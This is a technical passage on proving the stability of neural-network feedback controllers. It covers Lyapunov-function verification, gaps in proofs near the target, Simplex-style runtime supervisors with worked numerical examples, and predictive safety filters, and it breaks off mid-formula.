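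Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can also propose Lyapunov functions. In 2024, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat trained one to write a Lyapunov function as a formula when given a system's equations. They made the training examples by choosing a function first and then constructing a system that it proves stable. The transformer outperformed existing algorithms on polynomial systems and also found functions for some non-polynomial ones. None of these systems contained a neural controller, but the same approach could supply candidates for systems that do, since a candidate that passes the check proves stability however it was found.

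### Checking every state in a region

A verifier has to show that V(x⁺) − V(x) is negative throughout a region. The exact maximum of this difference is hard to compute, so verifiers compute an upper bound on it. A negative bound proves that V decreases throughout the region, but a positive bound is inconclusive because the true maximum could still be negative.

α,β-CROWN obtains its bounds by enclosing each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. Take a ReLU, the common network operation max(0, x), with an input between −1 and 2. The upper line is ⅔(x + 1), and the lower one can be any line αx with α between 0 and 1. Combining such lines through the controller, the plant model and V gives a linear bound on the whole expression, and the maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find.

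The enclosure is loose at x = 0, where the upper line gives 0.67 but the true value is 0. *Branch-and-bound* splits any box with an inconclusive bound and recomputes the bound on each half. If the split falls at 0, the ReLU is linear on both sides and the error disappears. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

*Mixed-integer programming* represents each ReLU exactly, using a binary variable for whether the neuron is on or off, and a solver searches the combinations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use this method for the networks and put linear bounds only on the plant's dynamics. After verifying one box, they extend it ring by ring without retraining. This raised the average certified area for their best pendulum design from 132 to 821.

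### Why the proof stops short of the target

Verification is hardest at the target because the quantity that must be negative is zero there. For the example plant under its baseline, x⁺ = 0.5x near the target, so V = x² changes by −0.75x². A verifier that bounds V(x⁺) and V(x) separately on the interval from a to b must allow for V(x⁺) = 0.25b² together with V(x) = a², so it can prove a decrease only if b < 2a. Eight intervals, each with ends that differ by a factor of 1.9, cover the states from 0.01 to 1. But no finite number of them reaches 0, and an interval that starts at 0 fails however short it is. More refined verifiers track how the two terms are related, but any remaining overestimate still makes the bound positive at the target.

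The design of V can add to the problem. Li and colleagues (2025) don't force V to be zero or to have its minimum at the target, so they expect some violations nearby.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from verification. They state that this can support practical stability under further conditions, but "does not establish asymptotic stability of the origin". However, the proposition they use to compute regions of attraction assumes that V decreases at every state except the target. It also assumes that the network outputs the correct holding command at the target, which the ordinary ReLU controller they describe does not ensure by design. From any state in their certified areas, the system therefore reaches the excluded neighbourhood, but its convergence to the target remains unproved.

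A numerical tolerance can have the same effect even when a proof doesn't explicitly exclude any states. One code example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial checks that V(x⁺) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) is below 10⁻⁶ instead of below zero. Wherever V is less than 10⁻⁵, the check can pass even if V increases. For V = x², this covers all states within about 0.003 of the target.

For continuous time, the tutorial gives a theorem, first published in the 2025 paper, that says what happens near the excluded part. It uses two levels of V, c₁ < c₂, and a box, and requires that:

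- dV/dt ≤ −κV at every state in the box with V between c₁ and c₂,
- the motion never points out of the box at a boundary state with V ≤ c₂.

Both level sets are then invariant. Every trajectory that starts in the outer set enters the inner one within a time of ln(c₂/c₁)/κ, because V decays at least as fast as e^(−κt). With c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.01 and κ = 0.5 per second, that is 9.2 seconds.

Inside the inner set, the system may circle forever or settle at a point near the target. The tutorial still treats the outer set as an estimate of the region of attraction, on the grounds that the inner set is small in practice. The approximation is reasonable for many uses, but it does not follow from the theorem.

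### Closing the gap with a local analysis

Close to the target, a smooth loop behaves almost like a linear one, whose stability depends only on its eigenvalues. Hu and colleagues use this to cover the excluded ball. They write the closed loop as

dz/dt = Az + g(z),

where z is the state scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the remainder g(z) shrinks with the square of the distance to the target. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, there is a quadratic function V_loc = zᵀPz with

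dV_loc/dt ≤ −(q − K‖z‖)‖z‖².

The constant q measures the decrease due to the linear part, and K bounds the effect of curvature. V_loc therefore decreases at every non-zero state closer to the origin than q/K. For dz/dt = −z + z² and V_loc = z², both q and K are 2, so V_loc decreases up to a distance of 1. This estimate is exact because z = 1 is another equilibrium.

The two parts of the proof join if the excluded ball, of radius σ, fits inside a level set of V_loc on which V_loc decreases. A sufficient condition is

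σ < (q/K) √(λ_min(P)/λ_max(P)),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. The solver's proof then brings the state into the ball, and V_loc takes it from there to the target.

Hu and colleagues apply this to two plants with three states each, the Lorenz system (a standard model of chaos) and an electromagnet that holds an iron ball in the air. For the Lorenz system, they exclude a ball of radius 0.1, and the condition allows up to 0.83. For the magnet, the excluded radius is 0.04 and the limit is 0.062. Its verified domain extends 1.5 millimetres to either side of a 7-millimetre air gap.

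These two examples come closest to strict Lyapunov stability, but one step is not rigorous because Hu and colleagues estimate the maximum curvature, K, from sampled states and may underestimate it. The permitted radius is inversely proportional to K, so for the magnet, underestimating K by more than 54% would invalidate the result. The Lorenz example has about an eightfold margin. They also sample only inside the excluded ball, although the level set of V_loc that contains the ball generally extends beyond it.

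A guaranteed bound on curvature over a slightly larger ball would fix both problems. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) derives such bounds for networks with a limited *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. The local analysis also needs the loop to be smooth at the target, where a ReLU controller may have a kink.

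### How large the verified systems are

| Plant | States | What the work establishes | Verification time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking and two others | 2 | Entry into a small inner set | 3 to 4 seconds | Li and colleagues (2025) |
| Lorenz system, magnet | 3 | Convergence to the target, with curvature estimated from samples | Not reported | Hu and colleagues |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Entry into a small inner set | 21 hours | Li and colleagues (2025) |
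| Cart-pole | 4 | Ultimate boundedness under disturbance | 13 seconds | Wei and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Invariance of one set | 58 hours | Li and colleagues (2025) |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Ultimate boundedness under disturbance | 8 minutes | Wei and colleagues |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | Ultimate boundedness under disturbance | 9.5 hours | Wei and colleagues |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | Convergence in over a million simulations, without a proof | None | Li and colleagues (2025) |

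The times for Wei and colleagues are for the decrease condition, which takes by far the longest, with a two-layer V. These times are not directly comparable with the others because the regions, networks and claims differ. Wei and colleagues prove ultimate boundedness for all disturbances up to a stated size, which the other proofs in the table do not include, but they exclude a larger neighbourhood. For their pendulum, this neighbourhood has a radius of 0.3, or about 17 degrees if the whole deviation is in the angle.

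The computation required grows quickly with the number of states because branch-and-bound has to split the region in every dimension. In the worst-case analysis by Wei and colleagues, if the verifier uses only the Lipschitz constant, halving the tolerance multiplies the limit on the number of boxes by 2ⁿ for n states. With curvature bounds the factor is 2^(n/2), which for eight states is 16 instead of 256. On the robot arm, the widely used solver dReal had not finished after 12 hours.

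Two-state examples remain common. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify only a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle. Training and verification together took about four minutes for the pendulum and three for the vehicle. The pendulum is an easy case, since the motor's maximum torque is about eight times the largest torque gravity can exert. For the vehicle, a plain quadratic V gave an average certified area of 56 after expansion, compared with 24 for the best neural V, so a more flexible function does not always certify a larger region.

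Neural designs did better in other cases. For a pendulum with angles up to 180 degrees and speeds up to 3 radians per second, Wei and colleagues certify 72 to 75% of the region, compared with 23% for a linear-quadratic regulator. For the cart-pole, the region in Li and colleagues' 2025 paper has more than 330 times the volume of the best earlier result.

Proofs for the twelve-state quadrotor lag behind its performance in simulation. Every simulated motion converged, but longer searches often still found states where V failed to decrease. Such a violation means that this V cannot be used to prove stability, though the loop may still be stable.

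### Controllers that are stable by design

Designers can avoid verification after training by choosing an architecture that gives a stable loop for every setting of its weights. The *Youla-REN*, from Ian Manchester's group at the University of Sydney, does this for linear plants. It combines the Youla parameterisation, a 1970s description of all stabilising controllers for a linear plant, with *recurrent equilibrium networks* (RENs). RENs have internal memory and are stable for any choice of their free parameters.

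In the example plant, the network would add a correction q to the baseline's command, so u = −0.7x + q. Its input is the error of a one-step prediction:

e = x − (1.2x_prev + u_prev),

where x_prev and u_prev are the state and command one step earlier. If the model is exact, e equals the previous disturbance, whatever the network does. The network's output therefore never returns to its own input, and training cannot create an unstable feedback loop. The state follows x⁺ = 0.5x + q + w. It stays bounded with any stable network, and it converges to 0 if the disturbances stop and q then fades to zero.

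The guarantee depends on a linear plant, an exact model, a stabilising baseline and enough actuator range. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.3. The prediction error then also contains 0.1x_prev, which closes the loop through the network. If the network can amplify its input by at most g, the loop is certain to remain stable only if 0.6 + 0.1g < 1, so g must be below 4. RENs can enforce a limit on g, but to choose that limit the designer has to know how large the model error may be. Clipping also restricts the result, because no command can bring the example plant back from beyond 5. Versions for nonlinear plants need a baseline that already stabilises the plant in a strong sense, and proving this may require a separate Lyapunov-type argument.

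### Is the last step worth proving?

A full proof would rule out a persistent oscillation in the unchecked neighbourhood of the target, which could wear out an actuator or spoil a precision task. The local analysis also takes little computation compared with the rest of the verification. It begins with the eigenvalues of a small matrix, and if any has a positive real part, the loop is unstable at the target. If the linear part is stable, a small constant disturbance causes a proportionally small offset, whereas a proof that the state enters a ball limits the offset only to the size of the ball.

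However, the proof applies to a model, and the real machine may have no equilibrium at the modelled target. Wei and colleagues stress that certification requires reliable knowledge of the dynamics. They treat the difference between model and machine as a disturbance with a known limit at each state, so the guarantee depends on that limit being correct.

Whether the last step holds on the real machine depends on the model error at the target. In the example plant, a slightly wrong growth factor causes an error that shrinks in proportion to the state, so the baseline still converges to 0. An unmodelled constant push of 0.02 does not shrink, and it moves the resting point to 0.04, just as a constant error in the network's output does. A complete proof that the model converges to 0 would then not hold for the machine. Sensor bias can have the same effect.

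The local analysis is therefore a useful design check, but it supports a claim that the real machine converges to the target only if the model error vanishes there. Otherwise, effort is better spent establishing a reliable bound on the model error, because a poor model can also invalidate the proof for the outer region.

### Do these proofs cover a supervisor?

Each current proof covers a plant and one fixed network, without a supervisor. Several also include the actuator's limits, because clipping the network's output is a fixed part of the control law.

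A safety filter with a single constraint is also a fixed formula, built from multiplication, division and a ReLU. α,β-CROWN supports all three, so an engineer could in principle include the filter in the expression it verifies. The check would fail in any region that contains an undesired equilibrium, because V cannot decrease there. A latched supervisor is harder to include, since the verifier must also track which controller is active and how V changes at each switch.

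The proof for the network alone still holds while the supervisor is inactive. If the supervisor never changes the command inside the verified level set, a state that starts in the set stays there and the supervisor never intervenes. This argument fails when an unmodelled disturbance or a model error pushes the state out of the set, which is the situation the supervisor is meant to handle.

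## What can a supervisor guarantee when nothing is known about the network?

Each proof in the previous chapter covers one fixed network. A supervisor can instead treat the network as a source of arbitrary commands and rely only on what engineers know about the plant and the baseline controller. The resulting guarantee is *containment with recovery*, which means that the state never leaves a known set, and whenever it leaves a smaller set within it, the baseline brings it back within a known time. This guarantee holds for every network, including a broken one, but it is weaker than stability.

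### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to install new control software while a system is running. If the new controller misbehaves, a trusted one takes over. The original problem did not involve neural networks, and the paper applies the architecture to a coating process in semiconductor manufacturing.

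The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides based on Sha's own, explains the idea with a sorting exercise. A programmer knows a slow sorting method well and is unsure of a fast one. The programmer can use the fast method, catch any failures, and fall back on the slow method, so that the answer is always correct and usually quick.

A physical system is harder to protect, because the supervisor has to act while the simple baseline controller can still keep the system stable. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a prototype that balances a rod on a moving cart. It uses two nested sets of rod angles and cart positions, both computed with Lyapunov's method. If the state leaves the outer set, the rod falls. The untested controller may act only in the inner set, and the baseline controller acts everywhere else.

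Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a formal version. For a plant x⁺ = f(x, u) and a baseline β, the recoverable set R is the largest set that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

f(x, β(x)) is in R for every x in R.

The supervisor must hand over whenever the network's command u would put f(x, u) outside R. It may also hand over earlier, which reduces performance but not safety.

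Phan and colleagues list three ways to implement this rule. The supervisor can simulate the plant for one step under the network's command, or compute every state the plant might reach within one step. The third way, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes as common, takes the least computation and does not use the command. The engineer shrinks R by the maximum distance the state can move in one step, and the baseline takes over outside the smaller set.

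### The example plant with an arbitrary network

Suppose the safety limit for the example plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, is |x| ≤ 5. All we know about the network is that its command, like any other, cannot exceed 1 in size.

When x is above 1.43, the baseline sends u = −1, so under the worst disturbance the state follows x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.95. It then falls only if x is below 4.75, so the baseline can recover any state below that value. At exactly 4.75, a constant disturbance of 0.05 holds the state where it is, so the baseline can contain that state but may never bring it back.

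The network's worst command is a full push outwards, which gives x⁺ = 1.2x + 1.05. This stays below 4.75 if x is below 3.083. If the network acts only while |x| ≤ 3.08, the baseline always takes over in time.

With a handover threshold of 3, two calculations prove containment:

- If |x| ≤ 3, the network acts and the next state is at most 1.2 × 3 + 1.05 = 4.65.
- If |x| is between 3 and 4.65, the baseline acts and the next state is at most 1.2 × 4.65 − 0.95 = 4.63.

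The set |x| ≤ 4.65 is therefore invariant, whatever the network does. The state also recovers, because the gap between it and 4.75 grows by a fifth at every step under the baseline and the worst disturbance. Starting from 4.65, the gap must grow from 0.1 to 1.75 before the state is back at 3. That can take 16 steps, or 10 without a disturbance.

A threshold of 3.08 would let the network act over a slightly larger range, but the state could then reach 4.746 and need 34 steps to return. Lowering the safety limit from 5 to 2 would restrict the network much more, allowing it to act only up to 0.79.

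The supervisor can be less strict if it checks the command as well as the state. At x = 4, any command of −0.1 or lower keeps the next state within 4.75, so the supervisor could leave a network in control while it steers inwards. But a network could then hold the state near 4.7 indefinitely without triggering a handover, whereas the state-based rule would let it hold the state no higher than 3.

### Why this is not stability

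This loop is not stable in Lyapunov's sense, because even starting arbitrarily close to the target does not guarantee that the state stays within 1 of it. Suppose there is no disturbance and the network always sends u = 1. Even from 0, the state moves to 1, 2.2 and 3.64. The baseline then brings it back below 3, and the network pushes it out again. After that, the state keeps moving between 2.6 and 4.6, although the supervisor works perfectly and the baseline is stable.

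With a lower release threshold, the baseline brings the state closer to zero before returning control to the network. If the baseline keeps control until |x| ≤ 0.5, the return from 4.65 takes up to 22 steps, after which the network can drive the state out again. A release threshold of 0.1 or less could keep the baseline in control forever, because a constant push of 0.05 holds the state just above 0.1.

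According to Phan and colleagues, early versions of Simplex disabled a faulty controller until a person switched it back on. This avoided repeated excursions. Without automatic return, either the state of the example plant stays within 3 for ever, or the baseline takes over permanently and brings it to within about 0.1 of the target. Automatic return allows more use of the network but rules out the second outcome.

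Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, prove a general theorem for supervisors that do return control. Their supervisor runs once every period Δ. The main conditions, in the terms used here, are:

- The baseline keeps the state in the recoverable set for ever.
- From a smaller inner set, no possible sequence of commands can take the state out of the recoverable set within 2Δ.
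- From every recoverable state, the baseline eventually brings the state into the inner set and keeps it there for at least Δ.

The first two conditions, with suitable timing, guarantee containment. The third adds recovery, and Desai and colleagues point out that the safety theorem does not need it. The theorem's only assumption about the network is that its commands belong to a known set.

The drone tests show why such a theorem is useful. An off-the-shelf flight controller, tuned for speed, overshot its waypoints and collided with obstacles. A controller trained from data usually followed a figure of eight but sometimes strayed dangerously. Both could fly most of the mission, so using only the baseline would have sacrificed a lot of performance.

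### Neural Simplex: retraining and handing back

An unchanged network could repeat its mistake after regaining control. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the network while the baseline controls the real plant. At every step, the network still outputs a command, which a simulator applies to a model of the plant. The training algorithm heavily penalizes each command that would lead to an unrecoverable state and rewards the others for performance.

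An experiment with a simulated inverted pendulum supports keeping unrecoverable commands in the training data. Phan and colleagues trained networks with two learning algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, the baseline's command replaced each unrecoverable command, both in the simulation and in the data. All 1,000 test runs of the resulting networks ended in an unrecoverable command, on average after about 15 steps. In the other version, the unrecoverable command stayed in the data with a penalty, and every test run lasted the full 500 steps. Using random recoverable commands as replacements worked no better than using the baseline's.

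The main test uses a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 fixed obstacles. A state is recoverable if the rover can brake to a stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its maximum braking is 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/(2a) = 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. Adding the 0.2-metre margin and a small allowance for gaps between its sensors brings the clearance it needs at that speed to 0.41 metres. The supervisor returns control to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

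The supervisor handed over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested each version of the network alone from the same 1,000 starting states:

| Outcome | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Target reached | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
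| Time ran out | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Retraining reduced the need for the supervisor but did not remove it. Timeouts rose at first, and the average reward was lower after 20,000 updates than before retraining, but both later improved. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, probably because those updates came from states where the network had failed.

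The rover also shows that containment is possible without a time limit on recovery. Its baseline brakes, turns to a random safe heading and drives until there is enough room to return control, however long that takes.

In a second case study, Phan and colleagues simulate an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The baseline switches the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which on its own gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it gave none. The guarantee covers only low blood sugar, because switching off the pump stops more insulin from lowering blood sugar but cannot bring high blood sugar down. A state therefore counts as recoverable if blood sugar will not fall below 4 millimoles per litre, even if it rises above the upper limit of 11.

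To avoid rapid switching, the supervisor can simulate the network for several steps before returning control, or wait until the state is far enough from the handover boundary. Neither choice affects containment as long as the supervisor keeps checking the network's commands. The guarantee also holds after the network is retrained, because it doesn't depend on which network is used.

### One extra step of delay

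The threshold of 3.08 assumes that the baseline acts at the very next step after the state crosses it. If measurement, computing or communication takes one more step, the network can push twice. The state can then reach 1.44x + 2.31, and the threshold falls to 1.69. If the network can act for n steps before the baseline takes over, the state must start below 10/1.2ⁿ − 5.25:

| Steps under the network | Highest safe threshold |
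|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 4 | None |

With a delay of four steps, the network can drive the state from 0 to beyond 4.75 before the baseline acts, so no supervisor of this type can guarantee containment. Shortening the delay with a faster processor may then help more than improving the network.

The 2Δ in the theorem of Desai and colleagues covers this kind of delay. The supervisor may detect a problem up to one period late, and the baseline may need up to another period to issue its first command. If Δ is one step of the example plant, their rule gives the threshold of 1.69.

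Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove safety without verifying the baseline controller in advance. Their supervisor checks the commands as the system runs, so the baseline can be a powerful controller such as a neural network. The checks add computing at run time and must finish before their deadline. Jäger and colleagues note that if they do not, such designs fall back on a stored safe plan.

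*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) states the time requirement as a formula. Each safety certificate is valid for a limited time, and the supervisor has to start computing the next one while

remaining valid time > longest computing time + one sampling interval.

If computing takes up to 0.3 seconds and samples arrive every 0.1 seconds, the supervisor has to start with more than 0.4 seconds left. The proof also assumes that the fallback takes over instantly. If slow actuators or a slow network connection delay the takeover, that delay has to be added to the 0.4 seconds.

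### A slightly wrong model

The recoverable set also depends on the model of the plant. If the true growth factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the baseline can recover only states below 0.95/0.25 = 3.8. From 3, the network can push the state to 1.25 × 3 + 1.05 = 4.8. The baseline then sends its full command, but the state grows to 5.05 and then 5.36 under the worst disturbance, and even the most favorable disturbance cannot bring it back.

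An error of 4% in the growth factor thus reduces the recoverable set by 20%, and the correct threshold is 2.2 instead of 3.08. An engineer who knows that the factor is between 1.15 and 1.25 can use 2.2, because the largest factor is the worst case. If the measured state can be wrong by 0.1, the threshold has to come down by a further 0.1.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict how an environment will change, warns that the same failure can occur in robots when differences between plan and execution use up the margin, so that a state predicted to be recoverable no longer is.

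A machine may also change after the engineers have computed the recoverable set, for example because of damage. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that estimates the difference between the model and the plant. The supervisor hands over control if the estimate exceeds a threshold or if the state is about to leave the set. *RSimplex* also replaces the baseline controller with a robust one that tolerates changes up to a known size. The proof assumes working sensors and actuators, and enough time between one physical failure and the next.

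In the example plant, the engineer needs a margin as well as a monitor, because some model errors are too small or too recent to detect. The monitor could compute x⁺ − 1.2x − u, which should equal the disturbance and therefore never exceed 0.05. Suppose the true factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the state is 1.5, the network sends 1 and the disturbance is −0.025. The next state is 2.85 and the monitor reads exactly 0.05, which is within its limit. The state is also below the handover threshold of 3, so the network acts again and can push it to 4.61. The monitor now detects the error, but the state is already beyond 3.8.

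### A robot with two baseline controllers

Jäger and colleagues test these ideas more completely on a robot that follows a path and must stay within 1 metre of it, as a delivery robot on a pavement would. The state consists of the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The baseline steers towards a point some distance ahead on the path, and its behaviour depends on how sharply the path curves.

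They compute the recoverable set before the robot drives, in two stages:

1. They find an ellipse of states around the path, given by V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ c, in which the baseline is *contracting*, meaning that any two neighbouring motions move closer together. They obtain candidates for P by solving a Lyapunov equation at sampled curvatures. For each candidate they search for the largest c at which the contraction condition holds throughout the ellipse and for every curvature in the permitted range.
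2. They divide the rest of the state space into cells and the curvatures into narrow ranges. For each cell and range, a *reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every possible motion over the next 3.5 seconds. If the set stays within 1 metre of the path and enters the ellipse, the cell is recoverable. Otherwise, they split the cell and try again, up to a fixed number of times.

The second stage finds recoverable states well outside the ellipse. Recoverable states differ between left and right bends, so keeping a separate set for each curvature range retains more of them than a single set valid for every curvature. At run time, the supervisor estimates which curvature ranges lie ahead and uses only the states that are recoverable for all of them.

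Jäger and colleagues analysed 24 settings of the baseline and chose two. Each analysis took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The slower baseline drives at 1 metre per second and has 752 recoverable cells, while the faster one drives at 1.5 metres per second and has 664. The supervisor lets the main controller continue if either baseline can recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the supervisor can switch from the slower baseline to the faster one when the state allows. It returns control to the main controller once the state is inside the ellipse.

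For most tests, the main controller was an ordinary path follower with an artificial fault that reversed its turning command. The supervisor predicted the state some number of 0.05-second steps ahead. The table gives the largest distance from the path, in metres, over all baseline settings. The simulator and robot results are for circular paths:

| Test | 1 step ahead | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
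|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations used for the analysis | 0.98 | – | – | – |
| Physics simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise | 3.28 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Real robot | 11.44 | 2.31 | 1.11 | 0.68 |

With the ideal equations, looking one step ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs, though with only 2 centimetres to spare. In the simulator, the supervisor needed to look 10 steps ahead. On the real robot, only a 15-step lookahead kept every configuration within the limit. Model error had the same effect in the example plant, but it was much smaller there. Looking further ahead makes the supervisor hand over earlier, and the extra margin compensates for slip and delay that the model leaves out.

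The margin is unproven. Jäger and colleagues chose the horizon by trial and call this tuning heuristic. The recoverable set still comes from the simplified equations, so a different floor, load or speed may need another horizon. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the analysis, which would be a better remedy.

Adding the second baseline helped in the ideal model but led the real robot to exceed the limit. In the ideal model, the main controller could keep control up to an average of 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 with each baseline alone. On the real robot with a 10-step horizon, each baseline alone stayed within the limit on every circle. The combination exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, when the supervisor switched to the faster baseline during a recovery.

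Only the last three runs used a neural controller, which Jäger and colleagues had trained to imitate a human driver. These runs took place on an urban track, with a 12-step horizon. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the supervisor intervened once per run, for about a second at most, not counting interventions at the start and end of the track. These runs show that the supervisor rarely disturbs a competent network. The tests with reversed steering are better evidence of what the supervisor can do when the network performs badly.

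The supervisor ran well within the robot's control period of 50 milliseconds. Over 81,749 decisions, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The robot has an Intel Core i7 processor, and a small embedded chip would be slower. The worst case was almost 150 times the average, and Jäger and colleagues recommend a formal timing analysis.

### Which switches does the robot's proof cover?

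One gap in the proof concerns changes of curvature during a recovery. The supervisor uses the states that are recoverable for each curvature range ahead, and Jäger and colleagues conclude that recovery is guaranteed even if the curvature moves from one range to another. But each calculation in the second stage assumes that the curvature stays within a single range. By the time the range changes, the robot may have reached a state that is not recoverable for the new range, even if its starting state was. The robot stayed within the limit in simulations with many such changes, so the problem may be rare. A proof would need a reachability analysis that lets the curvature change range during the recovery.

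Jäger and colleagues make a stronger claim about returning control. They argue that dwell times are unnecessary inside the ellipse, because V is a common Lyapunov function there, so the loop is stable "under arbitrary switching". An earlier paper on the same task, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), used an average dwell time to decide when to switch back.

The theorem they rely on is correct, but it requires V to decrease in every mode. They verified this decrease for one baseline at a time, over all curvatures in the range. Inside the ellipse, stability therefore holds however often the curvature changes, as long as that baseline stays in control. The result does not cover switching between the two baselines, because they have separate Lyapunov functions. It also does not cover switching to the network, because nobody has shown that V decreases under the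 network's commands.

A common Lyapunov function for all the baseline's modes does not constrain the network. In the example plant, V = x² is such a function for every growth factor from 1.1 to 1.3, because the baseline loop multiplies the state by a factor between 0.4 and 0.6 near the target. But if the supervisor hands control to a network at x = 0.5 and the network sends 1, the state moves to 1.6 and V rises from 0.25 to 2.56.

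Containment does not depend on the disputed claim. The supervisor keeps checking the network's commands after returning control to it, so it can switch back to the baseline as soon as it predicts a state from which the baseline could not recover. Keeping the robot near its path therefore requires no dwell times, provided that the recoverable set and the prediction are accurate. A proof that the whole loop converges to the path would also require the supervisor to prevent the network from raising V, but this supervisor checks only whether the baseline can recover.

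## Can the supervisor enforce a Lyapunov decrease itself?

The supervisors in the previous chapter check only whether the baseline can still recover, so a network can pass every check and still keep the state moving for ever. If a supervisor also rejects any command that doesn't lower a Lyapunov function by enough, the loop converges to the target whatever the network does. However, this guarantee depends more heavily on the plant model, and the network has less freedom.

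For the example plant without disturbance, take V = x² and let the supervisor predict the next state. It passes the network's command only if

V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9V(x),

and otherwise sends the baseline's command. At x = 0.5, a command of 1 would move the state to 1.6, so the baseline acts and the state moves to 0.25. A command of −0.2 would move the state to 0.4 and lower V from 0.25 to 0.16, so it passes. V falls at every step under either controller, and the loop therefore needs no dwell time.

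### Letting the network act while a stability condition holds

Kurtoglu, Yucelen and colleagues propose a general version of this rule in *Runtime Assurance With Stability Regulation*. The network controls the plant while a chosen stability metric holds. When the metric fails, a safe control law that always meets it takes over. The engineer can base the metric on Lyapunov stability, asymptotic stability, exponential stability or boundedness.

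In the example plant, if the supervisor requires only V(x⁺) ≤ V(x), the network can hold the state at 0.5 forever. If it requires V(x⁺) ≤ 0.9 V(x), the distance to the target shrinks by at least 5% per step. Requiring V(x⁺) ≤ 4 only keeps the state within 2 of the target. The baseline must also satisfy whichever condition the supervisor enforces. At distances beyond about 3.98, its full command no longer lowers V by 10%, so the factor 0.9 is usable only inside that range.

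A test at every step also rejects commands that raise V briefly and would pay off later. Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha, in *Global Asymptotic Stability of Nonlinear Systems while Exploiting Properties of Uncertified Feedback*, allow such rises by giving the supervisor a memory variable v. When the uncertified controller takes over, v starts at the current value of V. It then follows

dv/dt = −σ(|z|) + μ(V − v),

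where |z| is the distance to the target, σ is the required rate of decrease and μ is a positive constant. The baseline takes over only if V is falling too slowly and v has come down to meet it. V may therefore rise for a while, but only below a ceiling that sinks towards zero. The uncertified controller regains control when V would fall under it at a rate above a second, stricter threshold. The gap between the thresholds ensures a minimum time between switches.

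Wintz and colleagues prove global asymptotic stability for any continuous uncertified controller. In one example, the plant is dz/dt = u, the baseline is u = −z, and the uncertified controller is u = −z³, which is faster than the baseline far from the target and slower near it. Starting from z = 2, the cubic controller becomes slower than the baseline after 0.4 seconds, when z reaches 1. The supervisor keeps using it until about 0.9 seconds because V is still below v.

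In another example, the uncertified controller takes 2 seconds to compute a command that it should update every second, so it keeps applying the old one. With μ = 1, V drops, then climbs almost back to its starting value before the baseline takes over. Raising μ to 26 makes the rise much smaller, and the loop converges with either value. A held command is not a continuous function of the state, so the theorem does not strictly cover this example.

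The method requires a globally valid Lyapunov function for the baseline, and it does not account for limits on the state. Predictive filters handle such limits and obtain their Lyapunov function from a plan they compute as the system runs.

### A filter that always has a backup plan

A *predictive safety filter* borrows its structure from model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans several steps ahead, applies the first command and then plans again. At every step, the filter solves

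minimise ‖u₀ − π(x)‖² over plans u₀, …, u_N₋₁

subject to three conditions:

- the predicted states follow the plant model from the present state,
- every predicted state and command stays within its limits,
- the last predicted state lies in a *terminal set*, which a simple terminal controller keeps invariant.

Only the first command has to resemble the network's. The rest of the plan is a backup that proves a safe continuation exists.

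If the model is exact and the problem has a solution now, the problem will also have one at the next step, a property called *recursive feasibility*. The filter can drop the first command of its old plan and append one from the terminal controller. This shifted plan starts at the plant's new state and meets all the conditions.

A longer plan lets the filter work from more states. Suppose the example plant has no disturbance and a safety limit of 5, and the terminal set is |x| ≤ 1.43, where the baseline is not clipped. A one-step plan can reach this set from as far out as 2.02, a five-step plan from 3.56 and a ten-step plan from 4.42. But the filter applies only one command before it computes a new plan, so it never has to carry out the backup. Like other safety filters, it therefore does not ensure convergence.

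### Capping the predicted cost

Milios and colleagues obtain convergence by giving each plan a cost,

J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + V_f(x_N),

where the *stage cost* ℓ is positive away from the target and the *terminal cost* V_f accounts for everything after the last planned step. The filter may choose only plans with

J ≤ J_B(k),

where J_B(k) is a cap for step k. If V(k) is the cost of the plan it chooses, the next cap is

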